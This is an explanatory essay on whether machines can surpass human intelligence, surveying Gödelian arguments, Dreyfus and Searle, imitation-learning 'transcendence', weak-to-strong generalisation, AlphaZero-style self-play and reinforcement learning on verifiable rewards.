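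Penrose doubted that people are machines too complicated for humans to check. He thought evolution was unlikely to have given us such an obscure procedure for doing advanced mathematics, because our ancestors had no use for it. But evolution could have favoured a general ability to reason, which people later applied to mathematics.

His 1994 book also contains a new argument that does not require anyone to confirm the machine's consistency by examining it. Suppose a mathematician assumes that she is a certain machine *F*. She trusts her own reasoning, so she concludes that *F* proves only truths. She also trusts *F*′, the larger system formed by adding to *F* the assumption that she is *F*. Since she takes *F*′ to be consistent, she concludes that its Gödel statement, G′, is true. But she derived G′ from the assumption that she is *F*, so *F*′ can prove it, which Gödel's theorem rules out.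 Penrose concluded that she is not *F*.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that the mathematician's trust in her own reasoning causes the contradiction. A reasoner who claims to know that all her own reasoning is sound will reach a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) shows that the argument needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements containing those same notions. Such a notion of truth also produces the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. It also constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but only because of a feature that the paper calls pathological.

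### Dreyfus on skill and background knowledge

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on everyday skill instead of mathematics. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he claimed that digital computers can handle only separate, unambiguous pieces of information, and that everyday life does not come in such pieces.

One of Dreyfus's examples is betting on horses. A gambler usually considers a horse's age, jockey and past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and nobody can list every fact that could matter. A machine would never finish checking them all, and if it ignored most of them, it would sometimes miss the decisive one. Dreyfus thought people keep such possibilities on the fringes of consciousness without going through them.

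Language posed another problem. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A machine that had to settle the meanings of the surrounding words before it could interpret any word could never start. People avoid this by leaving meanings somewhat vague until they need to be more exact.

In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus put more emphasis on the body. People know how to move around a room or how far to stand from a stranger because they have bodies and have grown up among other people. He argued that nobody could write this background down as a list of facts and rules, because applying the rules would require more background.

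In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with superhuman people. Real gamblers also miss decisive facts, and everyone sometimes does worse than someone else. Dreyfus had conceded that a machine restricted to the usual facts might bet better than an average handicapper. If so, the machine would win more money over a season, even though it sometimes missed a decisive fact such as an allergy.

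The circle in language is not a barrier either. Suppose *x* = *y*/2 + 1 and *y* = *x*/2 + 1, so that each number depends on the other. A computer can start with 0 for both and recalculate them together, which gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. Similarly, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists over many stages, using the tokens that came before, so no token needs a settled meaning at the start.

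Dreyfus was largely right about programs that people write by hand. Researchers spent decades trying to write out common sense as explicit facts and rules, but never got close to the command of language that models now learn from text. But his 1965 claim covered all digital computers, however people program them. He thought no program could translate between natural languages or recognize varied, distorted patterns. Neural networks now do both on digital computers. His remarks about chess, read as a forecast, were also wrong.

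Dreyfus later argued that a neural network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared our needs and had a body like ours. This may well be true, though a robot body could give a network some of the missing experience, and human writing already records much of what people have learned from having bodies. But like the theorem claimed by van Rooij and colleagues, this argument is about how closely a machine can resemble us, not how well it can perform.

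### Searle's Chinese room

Other arguments concern what goes on inside a machine rather than what it can do. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral examination in which the machine defends its choice of words, explaining, for example, that "a spring day" would not scan in place of "a summer's day". If the machine could sustain answers this good, Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss them as an easy contrivance.

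In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not sufficient for understanding, even if the program's answers are perfect. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he cannot read. He looks up the characters by their shapes and follows the rules to pass out other characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it also only manipulates symbols according to rules.

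Some critics replied that the whole system understands Chinese, although the man in it does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. The scale makes this hard to judge by intuition. A language model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each token. A man who did one every ten seconds would need more than 60,000 years to produce one token.

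Whether or not the room understands, the example cannot establish a ceiling on performance, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a person's. With a better rule book, the room could answer physics questions better than any physicist, and Searle would still not understand the answers. The claim that a machine without understanding must fail at unfamiliar problems would need separate evidence. Searle also thought that some machines could understand, because he regarded the brain as a machine.

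### One thing a machine cannot do

Lucas wrote that he was not discussing "whether machines or minds are superior, but whether they are the same", and he called the question that machines fail to answer niggling, even trivial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* likewise says that, if Lucas is right, no machine can have the same cognitive abilities as humans. A machine could lack one of our abilities and still be far ahead of us in physics, medicine, engineering and almost all of mathematics.

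People have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself if he did. This doesn't show that everyone else is more intelligent than Lucas.

The exception would also matter very little in practice. Mathematicians could in principle derive nearly everything they publish from one standard list of axioms for set theory, so a machine confined to those axioms could in principle prove nearly all of it too. Gödel's theorem did not prevent recent machine proofs of open problems.

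Lucas allowed that people might one day build a device so complex that it had a mind of its own and could answer a Gödel question correctly. He would have said that they had created a mind and that the device was no longer a machine. Complexity alone could not turn an ordinary digital computer into such a device, because the computer would still follow a program. But if his argument were sound, it would rule out only machines of a certain kind and leave open what else people could build.

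Even for digital computers, the result would depend on the definition of superintelligence. A single exception would disqualify a computer under Good's definition, which covers all intellectual activities, but not under Bostrom's, which covers practically every field.

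## Can a system trained to imitate people outperform them?

Pretraining rewards a language model for matching what people have written, including their mistakes. Someone could therefore accept that machines can do things their designers cannot, and that no theorem about minds rules this out, but still doubt that a system trained to imitate people can outperform them.

Suppose a model learns only from a group of people's answers to questions on some subject. According to the source limit, the model's expected score on such questions cannot be higher than that of the best person in the group. The claim is only about individuals, so a model that outscored each person would disprove it, even if the model did no better than the same people working together.

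### Copies and majority votes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that the source limit holds for an exact copy, and then found a simple way around it. They use the word "transcendence" for a model that scores higher than every one of the experts who produced its training data. In their basic setting, *k* experts answer the same kinds of question equally often. The model has unlimited data, so it learns the frequency of every answer perfectly. The probability that it gives answer *y* to question *x* is then the average of the experts' probabilities:

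*f*(*y*|*x*) = [*f*₁(*y*|*x*) + *f*₂(*y*|*x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y*|*x*)] / *k*

The model's expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores. If three experts score 60%, 50% and 40%, the model scores 50%. An average is never higher than the highest number in it, so an exact copy cannot beat the best expert.

The proof applies to a model that samples answers at the frequencies it learned, which means a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures, a model can outperform its sources. Suppose every source is right half the time and otherwise picks one of two wrong answers at random. The right answer then makes up 50% of the data and each wrong answer 25%. A model that reproduces these frequencies is also right 50% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the right answer rises to two thirds, and at 0.1 it is about 99.8%. A model that always picks the most common answer scores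 100%.

Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at low temperature amounts to a majority vote among the experts. In the example, the vote works because the sources agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong. It also needs enough sources. Picking the most common answer, and guessing when there is a tie, is right about 56% of the time with three sources per question and more than 99% of the time with 100. A single expert can be enough if the model has many of his answers to learn from. If he knows the right answers but sometimes makes random mistakes, a model that has learned how often he gives each answer can avoid those mistakes.

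A vote cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes. Suppose the sources all give the same wrong answer to a fifth of the questions and are right 62.5% of the time on the rest, for an overall score of 50%. Picking the most common answer would score 80%, and neither more sources nor a lower temperature could raise that. A vote can even do worse than copying one writer at random, as it would if most writers believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia.

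### A chess player trained on weaker players

To test this in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on games from Lichess, a free online chess server. They started with about a billion games played in 2023. One model learned from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players rated up to 1300, and a third from players rated up to 1500. Each had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a written record of moves. The models did not receive the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings. The records included each game's result, but the training did not reward the models for winning.

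Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 scores roughly 95% against one rated 1000. As the theory predicts, the models surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures.

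Much of the improvement came from a small share of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to estimate the first model's chance of winning after the moves it made at low temperature and after moves it might have made at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the average chance by about two percentage points, but in some positions the gain was more than five. This fits the way weak players tend to play reasonably well until they blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so any particular blunder is uncommon, and a low temperature favors the more common moves.

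The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think its training data lacked variety. They measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. If a 1500 player's weaknesses come from things nobody at that level knows, a vote among such players cannot make up for them.

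This is plausible, but there were only three models, and the measurement left out most middle-game positions because they rarely repeat. Such a small model, playing without a view of the board, may also be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever games it learned from.

The successful models learned only from their sources' games and beat the best of those sources by a wide margin, so the source limit is false as a general claim. The models were still far weaker than a chess master. A thousand players rated 1000 who voted on every move might also play at about 1500, so the experiment is not evidence that imitation can beat an organised group. The researchers also warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

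### Combining what different people know

A simple vote wastes specialist knowledge because it gives a chemist's opinion about a contract as much weight as a lawyer's. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish voting, which they call *skill denoising*, from *skill selection* and *skill generalisation*. To test all three, they took a large network of facts about the world and replaced the names with invented ones, so that no model could have learned the answers beforehand. They created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, generated sentences from the experts' beliefs, and fine-tuned language models on those sentences.

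Denoising requires the experts' errors to be independent. In one experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these experts got more than 80% of the facts right when it always chose the most probable answer, but only about 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. The most common answer can be correct even when most experts are wrong, because the experts who know a fact all give the same answer, while the others' wrong answers are spread over many possibilities.

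Selection requires experts to write more often about what they know. It can work even when everyone outside a field shares the same misconception, if outsiders seldom write about that field. The proof about exact copies doesn't apply here, because it covers only experts who answer every kind of question equally often. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions and 50% of medical questions right, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If each of them writes 80% of the answers in their own field, an exact copy scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% on the same test, with no change in temperature.

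In the corresponding experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model still came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own areas.

A model must generalise to answer questions that no single expert can. One expert may know which town a person comes from, and another which river runs through that town, but neither can name the river in the person's home town. To name it, a model must have learned a general way of linking facts. The training data must therefore contain enough varied examples of linked facts that learning the pattern is simpler than memorising every case.

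Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 80,000 links between facts, each within one expert's area, then tested it on links that crossed between experts' areas. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations tend to occur together. When the model could write down the connecting fact before answering, it got more than 60%. It had learned nearly all the separate facts, so its main difficulty was combining them.

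Selection and generalisation help explain why a chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky when hardly any of the people it learned from could discuss all three. This gives it an advantage over every individual source, but not necessarily over a panel of specialists who consult one another, because they can also select and combine knowledge. The researchers say their scheme does not cover what they call skill discovery.

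### Can prediction demand more than writing?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argued that learning to predict text can demand more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is text that lists a product before its two prime factors, such as 8,051, 83 and 97. The writer can start with the primes and multiply them, but a model has to factor the product to predict them. Similarly, a scientist writes the results section of a paper after doing the experiment, while a model has to predict the results from the earlier sections.

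Pretraining penalises a model by −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a paper is about to report whether a drug worked. A model that has no information about the drug gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 and gets a penalty of 1 bit. If it has learned enough about the drug to give the true outcome a probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.15 bits. Training therefore favours the better prediction, even if no person could have made it.

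To predict which mistake a particular person will make, a model also needs to know something about how that person thinks, but the person can make the mistake without knowing this. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can reproduce a character's errors without being equally prone to error herself. He also points out that people may spend hours or days on a text, while the model has only a fixed number of processing steps to predict each token.

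This is a good reply to the claim that training on people's writing can't reward abilities beyond the writers' own. But a model may not acquire every ability that its training would reward. Yudkowsky grants that a model won't learn to factor large numbers this way. Rare skills also have little effect on the average penalty, so a model with limited capacity may do better by learning more common patterns first.

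Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting text almost perfectly is far beyond any person, but predicting it moderately well may be easier than being a human. Yudkowsky accepted the more modest claim that the task leaves room to improve beyond the human level, as almost any task does, including calculating the digits of pi.

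A model may also have an ability without using it. If a model detects that a game record comes from two beginners, its best prediction is a beginner's move, even if it could work out a better one. Developers therefore need a way to get a model to answer as well as it can, instead of as well as the likely writer would.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Researchers at OpenAI tested whether a poor teacher can bring out abilities that a model already has. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a weak model as a stand-in for the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels, errors included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on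 correct labels, and called its score the ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only learned to copy its teacher would have a PGR of 0.

On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between itself and a much weaker teacher, a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by changing the training to encourage confident predictions, so that GPT-4 could keep its own answer when it strongly disagreed with the teacher. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

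The researchers' explanation is that the student had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and the labels mainly served to specify the task. The labels did not limit the student's score, but its pretraining text included work by people far more capable than the small teacher, so the experiment does not refute the source limit for the training as a whole. Burns and colleagues also warn that a future model may have learned human behaviour so well that it can easily copy its supervisors' mistakes. GPT-4 probably had not learned the small model's mistakes this well.

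Later experiments support part of this explanation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that students gained more from weak teachers when the two made different mistakes. The correlation between teacher-student similarity and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in their accuracy. An important part of the gain came from drawing out knowledge the student already had, but the student also learned new things from the teacher.

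Other researchers have used simplified mathematical models to work out when a student should beat its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's advantage is at least as large as its disagreement with the teacher. A student can beat its teacher even if it is not a larger model. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a teacher that fits a linear formula to noisy data, and a student that fits the same type of formula, by the same method, to the teacher's predictions. The student does better if it gets an intermediate number of predictions, enough to learn from but not so many that it reproduces the teacher's noise. They cite a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, which similarly found that adding more of the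 teacher's labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

Too much training can have the same effect as too many labels. Oh, Song and Yun (*From Linear to Nonlinear*, 2025) analysed a simple neural network and found that, when data are plentiful, the student corrects the teacher's errors early in training but may get worse if training continues. Oliveira and Paquette (*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, 2026) showed that in another idealised network the student's error can be proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error by a factor of 10 would reduce the student's by a factor of 100. This is the best result an earlier theorem allows, but they also found conditions under which the student does not improve on the teacher at all.

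In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for better training methods, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, a type of task that the 2023 methods had handled badly. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000.

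The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Unlike a real supervisor of superhuman models, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that scored them against the correct answers. The student never saw those answers, but the agents could see from the scores which training methods were working, so the weak teacher was not the only source of information.

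### Shared errors and missing information

Even a model that uses its sources cleverly has limits, partly because the sources can share mistakes. Many doctors in 1800 treated fevers by bleeding the patient. A model trained on their books and sampled at low temperature might recommend bleeding more consistently than any of them. If the books also recorded which patients died, a model could in principle discover the mistake, but only by reasoning from those records instead of repeating the doctors' advice.

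More data does not remove an error that always points in the same direction. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that a model fine-tuned on labels with such a bias does not converge to the truth even with unlimited data. It adds that combining two biased sources generally does not solve the problem either. If one thermometer reads two degrees too high and another one degree too high, any weighted average of the two with positive weights will also be too high.

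The sources may also rely on the same misleading clue. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines cases such as photographs in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. A teacher that relies on the background can mislabel a seabird photographed on land, and a student may learn to do the same. The paper finds that the student's advantage can then disappear, and offers a remedy that does not require marking the misleading examples.

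Using other AI models as sources may not make the errors more independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. *CritICL* (2026) likewise finds that weak and strong models from the same family mostly fail in the same ways. A vote among a hundred such models may therefore be worth much less than a vote among a hundred people who learned separately.

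The other limit is information that the data do not contain. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, apply this to meaning. They ask how often a system can work out what a speaker meant from the words alone, without knowing the situation. If *p* is the probability that it chooses the right meaning, then

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(*M*|*U*) − H₂(*p*)] / log₂(*m* − 1)

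Here *m* is the number of possible meanings, and H(*M*|*U*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the meaning *M* after hearing the utterance *U*. H₂(*p*) is the uncertainty about whether the system's choice is right.

Suppose a builder shouts "Slab!" and is equally likely to mean "Bring me a slab", "Watch out for that slab" or "That's a slab". The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The formula gives a maximum accuracy of 1 − (1.585 − 0.918)/1 ≈ 0.333, or one third, which is the chance of guessing right. Someone standing next to the builder could do much better, because the situation would remove most of the uncertainty.

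Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so "Do you have chewing gum?" may be said without the word for "you". Using the internal representations of six AI models, they trained programs to identify the intended pronoun from a single line. They calculated that no system could be right more than about 93% of the time. A simple rule, which used the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I", was right 85% of the time, and the programs hardly improved on it. The largest AI model had 14 billion parameters, so a stronger one might get closer to the maximum.

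The theorem applies to every reader, including a person who sees only that line. It gives people no advantage over machines with the same information, though it does give a person who was there an advantage over a machine that has only the transcript. Under the theorem, the situation also includes earlier conversation, which a chatbot can often read. Information about the rest of the situation has to come from something other than the words. A model that could watch the television scene might see whom the speaker was asking for chewing gum.

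## Can a machine get past human level by learning from its own attempts?

A model that learns only from text picks up the mistakes the writers shared and lacks whatever they left out. A machine that sees the results of its own attempts has another source of information. In self-play, a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the results, as Samuel's checkers program partly did. No human has to supply the moves, though Samuel's program still depended on features that people had chosen.

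### From backgammon to Go

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained a neural network called TD-Gammon to play backgammon by having it play against itself. After every move the program estimated its chance of winning and adjusted its previous estimate toward the new one. At the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate toward the actual result. Starting from random play and a plain description of the board, it became about as good as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from the moves of human experts. A later version, which also used some hand-designed features, played 1.5 million games against itself and then lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Experts changed some of their opening moves after studying its play.

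Go took longer. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody could find good rules of thumb for judging a position, so programs had to learn how to do it. AlphaGo learned first from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and then from playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

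DeepMind's researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human professionals. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own games, was the stronger player within a day of training.

### How AlphaZero trains itself

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, made the method more general. Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone, with a separate neural network for each game. The network takes in a position and gives a probability *p* for each possible move, along with a number *v* between −1 and 1 that estimates the result. Training repeats three steps:

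1. *Search.* The program plays out hundreds of imagined continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network considers probable, moves that have led to positions with a high *v*, and moves it has not yet tried much. The share of continuations that start with each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. *Play.* The program chooses a move according to π, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends. The rules then give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
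3. *Update.* The program adjusts the network to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*.

Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the update reduces this penalty:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The sum is over all moves. This second part has the same form as the penalty in pretraining, except that the target comes from the program's own search instead of a human writer.

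Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of only 10%. The search finds no good reply to it, so half of the continuations it explores start with that move. Training then pushes the network's 10% toward 50%, and the next search starts from a better guess. Because the search looks ahead, it usually plays better than the network would alone, so the network nearly always has better moves to learn from. The results of the games correct the network's estimates when the search is wrong.

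After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with one minute per move.

| Game | Games of self-play | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (after three days' training) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish was already far stronger than any human. AlphaZero overtook it after four hours of training, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games. During play, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing more useful positions to examine. Chess programmers objected that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish. DeepMind later reported a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of a tournament, in which AlphaZero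 won 155 games and lost 6.

AlphaZero discovered the 12 most popular human chess openings on its own. It learned only from its own games, played by versions of itself that were nearly all weaker than the final one. It therefore surpassed the players it learned from by a far greater margin than the language models that learned chess from weak Lichess players did.

Board games suit this method unusually well. Their rules are exact, so a computer can easily simulate millions of games that play out just as real ones would. It can also score every game automatically and without error. Even two players who move at random will produce a winner in Go, which gives the program something to learn from the first game onward. Because the program plays itself, its opponent is always equally strong, and the result is rarely obvious in advance.

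Self-play can make a program superhuman on average but not in every position, because neither copy may ever try the moves that would expose a weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far above human level. Their program won most of its games by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones that it then failed to defend. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, learned the same method and won 14 of 15 games himself.

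### Language models with a checking program

Mathematics and programming share some of the advantages of board games, because a program can check the results. In a common method of reinforcement learning called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, often 8 or 16, and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The software then calculates an *advantage* for each attempt:

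advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). A Go program can start from random moves because those games still produce a winner, but a language model needs pretraining to get its first successes because random text almost never contains a correct proof. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can improve the model after that.

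### New ability or more reliable ability?

Much of the disagreement concerns a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the chance of solving a certain problem in one attempt is *p*, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the "base" models, which had not been through reinforcement learning, overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts per problem.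 Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model find correct solutions more often, but that the base model could already find them.

An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving one problem and a 2% chance of solving the other. Its pass@1 is 16% and its pass@256 is over 99%. Training raises the first chance to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls to about 51%, because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the published results this way.

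When *k* is large, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. They looked at the seven hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, excluded one that was ambiguous, and found at least one sound solution for five of the other six. They also saw the curves cross in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible.

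*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a proof that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. In Liu's simplified picture, a model chooses from a fixed list of strategies. Suppose it uses algebra half the time and geometry half the time. Of 100 problems, 60 can be solved only by algebra and 40 only by geometry, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If training raises the use of algebra to 90%, the average success rate rises to 58%, but the chance of solving each geometry problem falls from 50% to 10%. When every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in the average makes some problems less likely to be solved.

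Liu's statement that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" goes further than the proof, which uses the same mix of strategies for every problem. A model that learned to recognise geometry problems could use geometry for those and algebra for the rest, and lose nothing. Liu also gives counterexamples in which no strategy is indispensable. Most importantly, the list of strategies is fixed from the start, so the theorem cannot show that training never adds a new one.

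Reinforcement learning seems to change surprisingly little of what a model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a four-billion-parameter model whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was about 4% of the time. This mixture scored 18.4%. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the mixture kept more of the base model's variety.

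The base model could evidently do most of the writing once something else chose a few of the tokens. Those choices mattered, because the score reached only 14.7% when the researchers used the base model's own preferred tokens in the same places. Similarly, a strong chess player and a weak one may agree on most moves in a game and differ on the two or three that decide it.

### Evidence of new solutions

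Other researchers report that reinforcement learning produces solutions a base model cannot find. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that long training lets a model solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar result for families of artificial programming problems on which the base model failed every sampled attempt. Its training rewarded partial progress before requiring fully correct programs, which helps when every attempt would otherwise score zero.

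Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, built an artificial task in which they could check every step. A rule might allow the string "dff" to shrink to "b", for example. They pretrained a model on single steps, then rewarded it for shrinking a long string to the correct final letter by any route. For harder problems, writing out every step would take more than the 256 tokens the model was allowed. The pretrained model solved no problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved such problems within 16.

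The trained model had learned to combine steps, although the pretraining examples contained only single steps. For example, if "ae" can shrink to "c" and "bc" can shrink to "a", then "bae" can shrink directly to "a". The researchers also trained a model to copy its own successful attempts, and it did worse. A successful attempt may include an invalid step that did no harm, and a model that copies the attempt learns that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it discourages steps that occur more often in failed attempts than in successful ones.

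A sceptic could answer that the base model already knew every step and might have solved the problems with more room to write. This is probably right, but the same is true of much human expertise. Mathematicians use known theorems without proving them again from the axioms, and without such shortcuts many proofs would be too long to finish. Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits.

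Gains like these are possible even when pass@*k* scores fall, because some problems can become solvable while the total drops. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved no longer were. Luck could explain part of the gain, since a model with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

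In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight training attempts. Their method penalised failed attempts even when none succeeded, so the model could still learn what to avoid. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They conclude that ordinary training mostly trains the model on problems it can already solve in a few attempts, which makes its answers less varied without helping it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

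Cai and colleagues gave models help with problems at the edge of their ability. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. In three further rounds, each model first learned from 20 worked solutions from a teacher and then returned to reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 was then 9.8 points higher than that of the base models. A small amount of help produced this gain, but because the help came from outside, the result is weaker evidence about what a model can discover alone.

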